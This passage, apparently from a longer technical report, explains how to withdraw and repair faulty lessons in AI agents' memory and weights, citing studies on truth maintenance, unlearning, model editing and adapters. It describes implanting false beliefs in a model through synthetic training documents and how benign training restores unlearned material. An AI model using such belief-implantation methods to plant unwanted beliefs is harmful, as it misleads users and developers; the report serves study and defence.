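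Withdrawing a lesson takes it, and anything that depended only on it, out of use but keeps it on file. This requires a record of what depended on the lesson, which most memory systems don't keep. In *MemoRepair*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated deletions, corrections and tool changes in six existing memory systems and let each system update itself in its usual way. Between 70% and 94% of the affected entries stayed available to the agent, and at least 92% of its later actions still used invalid information.

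### Keeping track of reasons

AI researchers built software for this problem in the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces that software to a master's thesis Jon Doyle wrote at MIT. Doyle's truth maintenance system is a module that works alongside a reasoning program. Whenever the program draws a conclusion, it passes the module a record of what the conclusion depends on. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) explains that reasoning programs have to make assumptions and need a way to revise their beliefs when a discovery contradicts an assumption.

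The module treats each belief as a node and each reason for it as a justification. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications is currently valid, and "out" if none is. A belief that is out isn't necessarily false; the program just has no valid reason to hold it. A justification can require some nodes to be in and others to be out, and it is valid when all of these requirements hold.

In the sales example, the finance team has its own reason to export one month at a time. Its accounting software accepts at most one month per file.

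| Node | Justification | Before the log | After the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90-day export timed out | Observed | In | In |
| The server had a fault at that time | The server log | Out | In |
| The system has a 30-day limit | Timeout in, server fault out | In | Out |
| The agent should use the splitting script | Limit in | In | Out |
| Finance should export one month at a time | Limit in, or accounting software's limit in | In | In |
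| The total in the sent report is right | Script in | In | Out |

When someone reads the log, the server fault comes in. The lesson's only justification required the fault to be out, so the lesson goes out. The module then checks everything that the lesson helped justify. The script has no other justification, so it goes out. The advice to finance loses one justification but keeps the other, so it stays in. The module also checks whatever relied on the script, and the report's total goes out.

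The company therefore withdraws the script and leaves the advice in place. If the note to finance mentions a limit in the sales system, the company has to remove that sentence. The report's total now lacks support but could still be right, so somebody exports the whole period in one piece to check. If the export shows that the script dropped Sunday's orders, the company has to send the report's readers a correction, because changing a label doesn't fix the copies they already have.

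Suppose the agent had also written "the splitting script is our standard method", citing its use of the script, and then listed that sentence as a reason to keep using the script. These two beliefs could go on supporting each other after the original lesson was withdrawn. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) describes how Doyle's system prevents this by requiring support to be well founded. A belief's reasons must lead back to something that doesn't depend on the belief itself. An agent whose records reflect its own lessons needs the same rule.

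Doyle's module keeps one set of labels at a time. De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) instead stores, for each belief, the sets of assumptions from which it follows. *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems*, a set of lecture slides, calls each such set an environment and all of a belief's environments its label. Let N be the assumption that no server fault caused the timeout, M that the accounting software still has its one-month limit, and C that the script's pieces cover every day exactly once. The labels are then:

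- Lesson and script: {N}
- Advice to finance: {N}, {M}
- Report's total: {N, C}

If a conclusion needs two premises, the system combines each environment of one with each environment of the other, then drops any combination that contains a smaller one. A plan that relied on both the advice and C would get the environments {N, C} and {M, C}. When the log shows that N is false, the system deletes every environment containing N. The lesson, the script and the total then have no environments left, while the advice still has {M}.

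A developer can also read the labels in advance to see which beliefs would lose their support if N turned out to be false. The drawback is that n assumptions can form 2^n possible sets, which is over a million for 20 assumptions, although most beliefs need only a few of them.

Both designs require the reasoning program to report its reasons exactly. Language models don't do this reliably, so an agent's developer has to obtain the links between its conclusions and its reasons some other way.

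### Withdrawal without erasure

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as truth maintenance for memories in ordinary language. It replaces "in" and "out" with four states: active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the memory that the user lives in Sydney becomes superseded. A claim based on that memory, such as a guess about the user's commute, is marked as needing verification. A past decision that used the claim becomes historical only. The system changes how readily it retrieves each memory but never changes the text, so it can still answer questions about where the user used to live.

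In a test with 300 questions, PACMI answered every question about the past correctly. A system that overwrote its memories answered only 42% of those questions correctly, because it had lost the old values. Across all 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29.

Marking the dependent memories may have improved the answers, but the evidence is weak. When the researchers switched this step off, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.057). Switching off a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption. Each test case had only six old memories and the model usually saw five entries, so it could often work out the consequences of a change by itself. The benchmark also gave PACMI the correct links between memories,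 so a model only had to judge which memories the new evidence contradicted or replaced.

### Where the links come from

MemoRepair depends on the links even more heavily. It withdraws every entry it can reach from a bad one, so no stale entry stays in use if the links are complete. But a single missing link can keep it from reaching everything beyond that link. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

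Software can automatically log some of the links between a memory and what was built on it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, build these links from the agent's own log, which lists the memories and tool results behind each claim, plan and action, so no model has to guess them afterwards. But a developer has to add this logging before anything goes wrong. A simpler log might only show which memories were in the model's context, and treating all of those as reasons would mean withdrawing work that didn't depend on the faulty memory.

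Nobody logs the reasons in ordinary conversation, so a model has to write them down. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* with a system called Tether. In one simulated history, an agent checks a software library, which passes. The library relies on a component signed with a security key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice that revokes the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent retrieves the old result, which was true at the time, but nothing about the key, and publishes the library without checking it again.

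When Tether saves a result, it has a model list the exact versions that the result depends on. Before showing the result to the agent, Tether follows those links through the whole store. If anything along the way has failed, Tether shows the result as unsettled, a cue for the agent to check it again, but leaves the stored result unchanged.

The researchers generated 60 such histories, covering software, research and manufacturing. An agent whose memory had no links published 844 (62%) of the 1,364 items invalidated by a failure in something they relied on. An agent using Tether published 4 (0.3%), and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Marking every past result as unsettled after any failure was just as safe, but took 32% more checks than Tether. A developer without reliable links may still prefer that method.

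The 0.3% rate comes from conversations in which the user stated the links in the same message that asked for the check, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. The rate of invalid publications rose to 9.4% when the links were mentioned in a separate session before the check, and to 22.1% when they were mentioned afterwards. In that experiment, the agent published 1 of 370 invalid items when every link was on record, and 40 of 81 when at least one was missing. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B writing the memory and acting on it, the rate was 30% even in the easier conversations, because the model left out some links and failures.

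Even complete links to the original sources don't cover every change. *MemShift* tests memories such as a list of important contacts, which the user defines as people with a certain number of recent meetings. When its reference system monitored the records that a model cited in writing the list, it missed 16.9% of changed entries after ordinary updates to the records and 32.4% after the user changed some definitions. Most of the misses involved new records, such as a meeting that brought another person onto the list. Similarly, software that monitors only the three failed exports behind a lesson will miss a long export that works, so it has to check for new evidence as well as changes to the old.

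### Rebuilding what the system withdrew

Withdrawing a script stops it from doing harm, but the agent may still need a replacement. MemoRepair withdraws all the affected entries before it repairs any. Skipping this initial withdrawal would nearly halve the repair time, but the agent could use stale entries during the repair. For each withdrawn entry, MemoRepair either recalculates it, has a model rewrite it from sources that are still valid, or leaves it withdrawn. MemoRepair restores a rebuilt entry only if it passes its tests and everything it depends on has also been restored.

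Some entries cost more to rebuild than they are worth. If entry i has value w_i and repair cost c_i, MemoRepair chooses the set that maximises

Σ (w_i − λc_i),

where λ sets how much cost counts, and the set must include everything that its members need. Suppose a summary has value 1 and cost 4, and a script that needs the summary has value 5 and cost 2. With λ = 0.5, the summary scores −1 by itself and the script scores 4, so the best choice is to rebuild both, for a total of 3. Judging the summary alone would lose the script as well.

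Across two benchmarks and three kinds of change, MemoRepair restored 5% to 45% of the entries that it could try to repair, so most withdrawn entries stayed withdrawn. It restored 91% to 94% as many entries as attempting every possible repair did, at 57% to 76% of the cost. Zhao and colleagues also report a task score, but they calculate it from the number of missing and stale entries, so it doesn't show that agents completed more tasks.

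A model can also rebuild an entry incorrectly. *MemShift* separates this problem from the failure to notice a change:

accuracy on changed entries = (1 − m)r + ma.

Here, m is the share of changes that the memory misses, r is its accuracy on entries it rebuilds, and a is its accuracy on the others. After the user changed the definitions, a system that missed every change got 7.5% of the affected values right. Another system detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to recalculate the values, but got only 6.7% right, while exact calculation got all of them right.

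None of the four open-weight models tested rebuilt more than 25% of such values correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rebuilt 91.8% correctly when it saw every relevant record and 50.0% when it saw only a selection. Having Qwen write a program to calculate the values closed much of the gap. Developers should therefore use code to recalculate stored values that follow a fixed rule, and use a model only for entries that need judgment.

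Wang, Yu and colleagues' method, dependency-guided rollback repair, starts after somebody has identified a faulty memory. It traces what the memory affected and keeps any claim or plan with at least one source outside the affected part. In keeping with Doyle's rule, affected items can't count as support for each other. The method then deletes the faulty memory and repeats only the steps needed for the final answer.

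The test for independent support is lenient. A travel plan that sets a destination and a budget passes if one sound source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. In the sales example, the same test would keep the whole note to finance, including the false sentence about the sales system.

The researchers tried the method on 150 constructed failures in shopping, travel and customer support, using the old model GPT-4o. They also ran each successfully repaired request again with the repaired memory. Their percentages work out as follows:

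| Repair method | Correct after repair | Still correct when run again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback repair | 128 | 94 | 5.7 |
| A model decides what to repair | 116 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair, but repeating nearly every step | 126 | 117 | 24.0 |
| Erase the whole memory | 61 | 49 | 4.0 |

Rollback repair was best at fixing the immediate answer (85.3% compared with 77.3% for the model's own choice), but its repairs lasted less often, and the error returned in 26.6% of the cases it had fixed. The choice therefore depends on whether the company needs one corrected answer or a memory it can keep using. The experiment provides little evidence about withdrawing dependent memories, because 141 of the 143 that the method considered had independent support, and it withdrew none.

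### Can a system undo the damage?

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that contamination is "structurally irreversible" and that a system must stop bad skills before it uses them. Flaws can pass from old skills into new ones, and skill libraries don't usually record which skills a model could see when it wrote another, so nobody can later find every skill that descends from a bad one.

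They tested this on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. Over five rounds the agent added every skill it wrote. Its success rate peaked in the third round and then fell. The researchers tried two ways of cleaning up the final collection:

| Skills in use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Third round, 105 skills | 62.3% |
| Fifth round, 179 skills | 50.0% |
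| Fifth round, without eight harmful skills | 51.7% |
| Fifth round, without those eight and all their descendants | 56.7% |

Deleting the harmful skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost, and deleting the skills derived from them as well recovered 6.7. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had led to two others, for merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the original skill, the agent still failed four of seven related tasks.

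Their alternative sorts skills into three levels of trust. A new skill starts as Cold, which means the system only stores it. It becomes Warm if it has the right format, doesn't lower success on 14 held-out tasks, and passes a model's review for invented or contradictory advice. A Warm skill becomes Hot only if adding it to the Hot skills already chosen improves their joint result. The agent sees only Hot skills, so a rejected skill can't influence the next ones. With this system, success rose in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills. Without the joint test it reached only 64%, so skills that seem harmless alone can interfere with each other.

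This is good evidence for testing skills first, but it doesn't show that the damage is irreversible. Removing the descendants recovered over half the loss. The obstacle was missing information about where skills came from, which a developer can record from the start. A company that had kept a copy of the third-round collection could also restore it, though it would lose the 74 skills added since. Shang and colleagues didn't test restoring a copy or rebuilding the deleted skills.

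The 5.6 points that were not recovered are also only about three tasks out of 50, and the confidence intervals around the success rates are about 30 points wide. Part of the third-round peak was probably luck, which a repair could not restore. On a second benchmark of short commands, the agent did better with all 179 skills (65.5%) than with its three original ones (57.5%), so the collection was still useful for some work.

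The repair papers report better recovery than Shang and colleagues partly because they measure different things. Shang and colleagues measured how well an agent did its tasks after they deleted skills. MemoRepair counts the entries that passed its tests and returned to use. Rollback repair is scored on the request that had failed, with the faulty memory already identified. Nobody has directly tested Shang and colleagues' claim by running these repair methods on their contaminated collection.

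Screening lessons before they are saved also can't replace withdrawal, because a good lesson can go out of date. In Tether's histories, every withdrawn result had been true when the agent saved it. A developer should therefore use admission tests, record which lessons a model could see when it wrote each new one, and keep dated copies of the memory. If a lesson then turns out to be bad or goes out of date, the software can use these records to find the later lessons it may have influenced.

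### Actions that can't be undone

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 (6%) included some way of rolling back. The share in the field as a whole may be lower, because many of their searches targeted rollback and related topics. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after memory goes wrong, or what resources it takes. Wang, Yu and colleagues report both, but only for constructed cases.

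The survey's count combines tasks of very different difficulty. Restoring an earlier version of a memory requires only a copy. A half-finished job is harder, because the software has to reverse or complete the steps it has already taken. Actions that have reached the outside world, such as a payment or an email, are the hardest, because the company can only ask for the money back or send a correction. Rerunning a task could make the payment or send the email twice, so Wang, Yu and colleagues repeat such steps only if the developer provides a way to reset or compensate for them.

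Ding and colleagues recommend linking every action to the records that justified it. If each sales report lists the lessons and scripts used to produce it, the company can find every report that used the splitting script and recheck first the ones people still rely on. Without those lists, it would have to recheck every report since the first timeout.

### When a publisher withdraws a source

A lesson can also rest on an outside source, such as a manual, a dataset or a scientific paper, that its publisher later withdraws. A retraction for fabricated data removes the source's support for the lesson without showing that the lesson is false, so the lesson should stay in use only if other evidence supports it.

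The notice normally names the source, not the lessons people drew from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested a similar problem with 24 real security warnings about software libraries in the programming language Go. When the user forwarded a warning and asked the agent to check the library again, Tether followed the links and the agent published none of the items that relied on it. Without links, the agent published 62% of them. But when the user mentioned a warning in passing and gave only a range of affected versions, both systems failed to mark most of those versions as unsafe, and the agent published about two thirds of the affected versions themselves.

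A lesson should name the exact version of every outside source it uses. Software can then regularly check that list against publishers' correction and retraction notices, which is more reliable than counting on a model to recognise an affected source in conversation. If the model was trained on the source, however, withdrawing the lesson won't remove the source's claims from the model's weights.

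## When the lesson is in the model's weights

Suppose the company had also fine-tuned the sales agent's model (trained it further) on a year of Monday records. The model now splits long exports even when its memory is empty. After the server log turns up, the company can delete the written lesson and withdraw the script, but the model will still split long exports.

A written lesson is stored on a specific line of a file. It can include its source, and software can hide it for one task. A lesson in the weights has no single location or recorded source and can't be turned off separately, because training on any one text slightly adjusts many weights that other texts also adjust. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, call this entanglement and point out that the information about which source contributed what is typically lost. *DebugLM* (2026)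 tries to restore some of this information by training a model to name the dataset behind a response. The model is also trained to refuse when an answer would draw on a dataset the developer has blocked, but it still contains the blocked material.

### Damage to other abilities

Training a lesson into a model can also weaken unrelated abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer. Its severity varies a lot in current models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies in which scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell by about 2% in one case and about 10% in another.

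The training method matters. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, caused less forgetting than training it to imitate given answers, with equal or better results on the new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that one quantity predicts the amount of forgetting:

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)], averaged over examples of the new task,

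where π₀ is the original model, π is the tuned one, and KL measures how far apart their probabilities for possible answers are. A developer who has two equally good ways to teach a lesson should therefore prefer the one that moves the model less.

Mixing old material into later training also helps. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model that had been trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions lost an extra 13.1 points when training continued, but only an extra 1.1 points when 6.25% of each later batch came from the model's earlier training texts. All this applies to corrections too, because any repair that trains the model further can cause new forgetting.

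### Retraining without the data

The most thorough correction is to train again without the bad records. The retrained model then keeps only what it can infer from the remaining data. Retraining a whole language model is usually too expensive, but the sales company only has to repeat its own fine-tuning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, that the unwanted data never affected. If the company trained month by month and the first bad record dates from September, it can go back to the August checkpoint and repeat the later months' training without the bad records.

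SISA, a method from 2021, reduces the retraining needed to remove a record. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models. Removing a record then requires retraining only the model trained on its shard. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes this as rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a specialised training process and far more storage.

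Lessons from repeated work pose a further problem, because the same lesson turns up in many records. If n affected records fall at random into S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^n).

With ten shards, one bad record requires retraining one model. A year of 52 Monday reports requires retraining an average of 9.96 of the ten, so sharding avoids almost no retraining. To limit the retraining, the company would have to group its records by subject, with everything about the sales system in one shard.

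Newer designs put the separable parts inside a single model. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 neurons are active for every article, and each article also activates a fixed selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Facts shared by many articles are stored in the neurons that are always active, while details unique to one article are stored in that article's selection. To remove an article, the software stops activating its selection. The resulting model closely matched one retrained without the article, whereas two ordinary unlearning methods damaged related facts about as fast as the target facts.

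In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steered a model's knowledge of biology into a dedicated set of weights and then deleted those weights. Restoring that knowledge to its normal level took 92 million tokens of biology text, about as many as models that had never trained on biology articles needed (85 to 92 million). Restoring it after a standard unlearning method took 13 million. The design slowed general learning by about 6%.

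In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained removable modules in models of up to five billion weights. Removing a module again had nearly the same effect as leaving its data out of training. Leaving data out doesn't remove an ability entirely, though. In a test on children's stories, the model without one topic's module handled that topic as well as an ordinary model did 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen the topic matched the ordinary model at 65%.

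The main limitation for an agent's developer is that, in all these designs, somebody has to decide before training starts what should be separable. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to extend their design to data that a company adds later by fine-tuning. The sales agent's model learned to split exports through this kind of fine-tuning.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one subject, for instance that the sales system has no export limit. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the standard tests check whether the edited model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is paraphrased, and keeps its answers about unrelated facts. They don't check whether the model acts on what follows from the new fact.

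The 2024 benchmark RippleEdits does test the consequences of an edit, and editing methods do badly on it. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits. AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, scored 1.00 when a question referred to the subject by another name, but 0.21 on logical consequences of the edit. It scored 0.48 on one kind of two-step question and zero on another. All three methods compared scored zero on that second kind, so that part of the test may be at fault. An edited sales agent could therefore state correctly that there is no limit and still split the export.

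Model editing becomes less reliable when edits are repeated. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested models under realistic conditions after up to 1,000 sequential edits. The edits worked 9.3% of the time on average, except with one variant of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) used negated questions and fact-checking tasks to show that even successful edits often rely on shortcuts.

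One remedy is to edit the linked facts at the same time. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a relative improvement over the strongest competing method of 9.4% on multi-step questions and 15.8% on four-step questions. But the method has to be given the linked facts, so the company again needs a record of what depended on the lesson.

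Changing a belief more thoroughly takes much more text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write 40,000 varied documents consistent with a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents along with ordinary web text. The trained model used the claim when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed such tests.

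The new beliefs were also hard to correct. Except for some of the most absurd claims, the model mostly kept them after a warning that it had just been trained on something false, and after four rounds of debate with another model. A developer could use this method to replace a false lesson with a true one, but if the replacement is wrong, it will be hard to correct too. A year of work records that all fit a 30-day limit is like such a collection, but smaller and more repetitive. Slocum and colleagues found that variety was a key reason their method worked, so the model may have learned the sales lesson less deeply, but nobody has tested this on work records.

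### Unlearning by further training

Unlearning trains the finished model to stop producing certain material. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, so each pass over the unwanted text makes the model less likely to produce it. This takes far less computing than retraining, but often only suppresses the material. When Ghosal and colleagues used a method of this kind to unlearn the Harry Potter books, fewer than ten steps of training on other parts of the books undid the unlearning.

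Harmless training can also bring back unlearned material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that knew facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it either on other facts about those ten or on similarly worded questions about different authors ("What is the full name of the author born in…"). The similarly worded questions brought the forgotten names back more readily. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the same authors restored nothing, while training on the similarly worded questions restored names within a few steps.

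Yoon and colleagues explain this by measuring which words the model had become less likely to produce. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase around each name, and the name itself much less, so any later training that restored the phrase made the name accessible again. When they paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the model did not recover the names in the same test. Paraphrasing also reduced the damage to the model's knowledge of the other 190 authors, where the average score was 0.31 with paraphrasing and 0.16 without it.

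These tests mainly used Llama-2-7B, an old model, but other work fits the explanation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely changed the first two thirds of a model's layers and mainly altered the last ones, which are closest to the output. Using a larger model doesn't seem to help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that both unlearning and leaving the data out of training became easier to reverse as models grew, but unlearning did so faster. *CATA* (2026) found that unlearning one thing can partly restore something the model unlearned earlier.

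This is awkward for an agent that does the same job every week. If the company makes the model unlearn its export habit and later trains it on new Monday reports, those reports will have nearly the same form as the ones it learned the habit from. No one has measured whether work procedures return the way names do, so the company should test for the habit after every training run, not just after the unlearning.

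### Removable adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. In the usual form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the model uses

W′ = W + BA

in place of a table of weights W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. With B at 5,000 by 16 and A at 16 by 5,000, the adapter holds only 160,000. Unloading it gives back W exactly, so a lesson in its own adapter has an address and a switch.

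That holds only if the rest of the model stays frozen. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), training a small model on Korean with an adapter raised its prediction error on earlier material by 0.12. When the output layer could also change, the error rose by 2.82. An adapter also can't be removed cleanly once a developer has merged it into the main weights and trained the model further.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compares lessons stored as text with lessons stored in adapters. In its system, an agent that fails a task reads the record of its attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of a better procedure. Software then trains an adapter on the examples and stores it in a library. Writing the examples and training the adapter takes about eight minutes in total. When the agent fails a similar task, the software loads the matching adapter for a second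 attempt. If that attempt also fails, the agent tries once more without the adapter.

On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, the model Qwen3.6-27B got 64 right at first and 92 after this process. Putting the same kind of reflection in the model's context gave about 17 fewer correct answers. The researchers also compared the share of initial failures that each arrangement recovered:

| Where the lessons were | Failures recovered |
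|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each failure | 27.7% |
| One text file | 18.1% |
| One small adapter for all failures | 16.7% |
| One larger adapter for all failures | 14.6% |
| An unrelated adapter, loaded on purpose | 9.6% |

The first row overstates how well the adapters worked, because seven of the 28 recoveries came from the last attempt, which used no adapter. The adapters recovered 21 of 101 failures, or about 21%. If the agent with the text file had no extra attempt, its 18.1% is only slightly lower. Separating the lessons seems to matter more than storing them in weights, since both shared adapters did worse than the text file.

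For repeated mistakes, Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had failed and gave it each one three more times, with up to two attempts each time. Their percentages work out as follows:

| | Plain retries | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the first time | 42 | 52 |
| Solved all three times | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |
| First-time successes that lasted | 42.9% | 67.3% |

Adapters nearly doubled the number of lasting repairs, although four fifths of the tasks still had none. Of the 17 extra tasks with lasting repairs, 13 came from GAIA, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the difference was a single task. The experiment shows that saving a lesson works better than saving none, but it did not include a text memory, so it does not show whether lessons work better in weights than in text.

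The results on lost abilities are reassuring mainly because of the system's design. The agent always makes its first attempt without an adapter, so a bad one can't spoil work the agent would have got right. On a retry, however, loading the wrong adapter did worse than loading none. The software loads an adapter only if the new task is similar enough to the one it came from. With a similarity cut-off of 0.55, it never loaded an adapter from a different benchmark, and success rates didn't drop until the cut-off fell below about 0.30. None of the main strategies in the comparison retrains the whole model, so the paper doesn't measure how much ability the model would lose that way.

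### Which lessons to move into weights

Lessons should be stored as text by default. Text is easier to read and withdraw, and it still works when the company changes models, whereas Kansal and colleagues' adapters work only with the model they were trained for.

A lesson is a candidate for training into the weights if it describes a general way of working that is unlikely to go out of date, has passed its admission tests, and keeps failing to change the agent's behaviour when supplied as text. Checking an exported file for missing days before using it could qualify. The 30-day limit shouldn't, even if it were true, because the vendor could remove it at any time. Company rules, prices and personal details shouldn't qualify either. Nor should warnings against an action, because ordinary work seldom corrects them.

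A developer who does move a lesson should give it its own adapter, leave the adapter unmerged, and keep:

- an untouched copy of the base model, and a checkpoint from before each training run;
- the written lesson, its records and the exact training examples, so that the company can retrain without the bad ones or teach the lesson to a new model;
- a log of which tasks used the adapter, because its influence passes into their records;
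- two sets of test tasks, one that shows whether the behaviour is present and one that covers the agent's other work.

The company should run both sets before training, after training, and again after unloading the adapter. If the agent still splits its exports with the adapter unloaded, the habit has another source, perhaps an old record in memory or a second adapter trained on work from the same Mondays.

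## Who may change what the system has learned

The sales agent wrote its lesson about exports by itself, and nobody at the company questioned it until the server log turned up. The company could have required a person to approve the lesson first, or had a separate process write the lessons.

| Who changes the memory | Speed | Accuracy | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, freely | A lesson can apply to the next task | Mistakes take effect just as fast | None until something goes wrong |
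| The agent drafts, a person approves | Each lesson waits for the person | The person may know things that no record contains | Grows with the number of drafts |
| A separate process, after each task or in batches | Minutes to hours after the work | The process can compare records and check claims | Little, unless somebody reviews its output |

Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, edit and delete files as it works. The developer's application carries out each request, so it can refuse one. Giving an agent this much freedom suits private notes whose errors would do little harm.

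Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* demonstrates drafting and approval. A user asked how many orders a shop had in 2025, and the agent answered 11,450. The user complained that this looked too high. From the complaint and the record, a model drafted a question about whether the count included test orders, instead of drafting a rule. The person responsible for the data confirmed that orders marked "INTERNAL" were tests, which made the right answer 10,891. With three lessons approved this way, accuracy on 33 new questions rose from 48% to 100%. Snowflake built the demonstration around three missing business rules, so it shows how much the right rule helps but doesn't measure how often review finds it.

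In *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), the agent doing the task can read the memory but not change it. After the task, a second agent, the curator, reads the record and the grade and updates the memory. On questions about a database whose structure changed halfway through, the agent passed 39% without memory and 70% with it. When the curator could also query the database to check a lesson before saving it, the pass rate was 73%. The 95% intervals for the two rates with memory were ±16 and ±5 points, so the three-point difference may be chance. The experiment didn't include an agent that writes its own memory, so it doesn't show whether separating the two jobs improves accuracy. The curator could check lessons with read-only access to the database, which limits the damage it can do.

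### How well people catch errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six that it missed, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943.

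Anthropic was arguing for the automatic check, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving a lesson differs from approving a command. Still, the result is a reason not to treat approval as proof. Suppose a lesson is 80% likely to be right, and a tired reviewer approves 98% of right lessons and 86% of wrong ones. Approval then raises the probability that the lesson is right only to 82%.

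People who review what a system has learned may accept bad lessons and reject good ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions if a correction meant extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 9.0% of the general public and 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice, but that rejecting correct advice was more common in both groups.

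Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, measured how much work careful review creates. They had people label 120 proposed lessons, of which 67 were safe to save, and compared rules for deciding which to admit automatically. Their percentages work out as follows:

| Rule | Admitted automatically | Wrong ones among them | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the source and scope | 105 | 39 | 5 |
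| GPT-5.5 decides | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| Send every lesson without independent support to a person | 61 | 2 | 59 |
| Also weigh counterevidence and how the sources depend on each other | 31 | 1 | 83 |

The most elaborate rule prevented only one more error than the simpler one above it, but sent 24 more lessons to people. In a harder set of 133 proposals from coding agents, two reviewers gave the same verdict on only 78. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a lesson or investigate it further, and they never both wanted to admit the same lesson.

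A company should therefore have people review only the few lessons that could do serious harm. *memorywire* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer exactly what a new entry would change in the memory. Asking a specific question may help more. A reviewer may know the answer to "Did the sales system have a fault on 2 November?", whereas "Approve this lesson?" is easy to accept without thinking. Anthropic's usage data fit this idea, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single permission requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

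### How current products handle it

Anthropic launched memory for its managed agents in April 2026. Each memory store is a collection of text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change creates a version that nobody can edit, although an administrator can remove sensitive content from old versions. The history shows who changed what and when, and a developer can undo a change by copying the old text back. Anthropic may delete all but the most recent versions after 30 days, so a company that might discover a mistake months later should export the history.

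Agents can write to a store by default, but a developer can make it read-only. Anthropic gives the example of a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable stores for individual users.

According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the "dreaming" process reads one store and up to 100 past sessions in a batch, then writes a new store. This takes from minutes to a few hours. The process merges duplicates and replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. It leaves the old store unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Developers can also skip this review and let the changes take effect automatically. Dreaming was still a research preview in late 2026.

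Keeping the old store is sensible because models often damage lessons when they merge and rewrite them. The latest value can also be wrong, for example if it comes from a one-day exemption. The developer should try both stores on the same tasks before switching to the new one.

GitHub's Copilot Memory relies mainly on checking facts when they are used. Its coding agents save facts about a software project together with the lines of code that support them. Before relying on a fact, an agent checks those lines against the current code. Shared facts can come only from the activity of users who are allowed to change the code, and the project's owners can review and delete them.

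GitHub (2026) decided not to clean up the memory in batches because that would be complex and expensive, and agents would still have to check for recent changes. It reports that developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Accepted changes aren't necessarily correct, but these figures come from developers' ordinary work.

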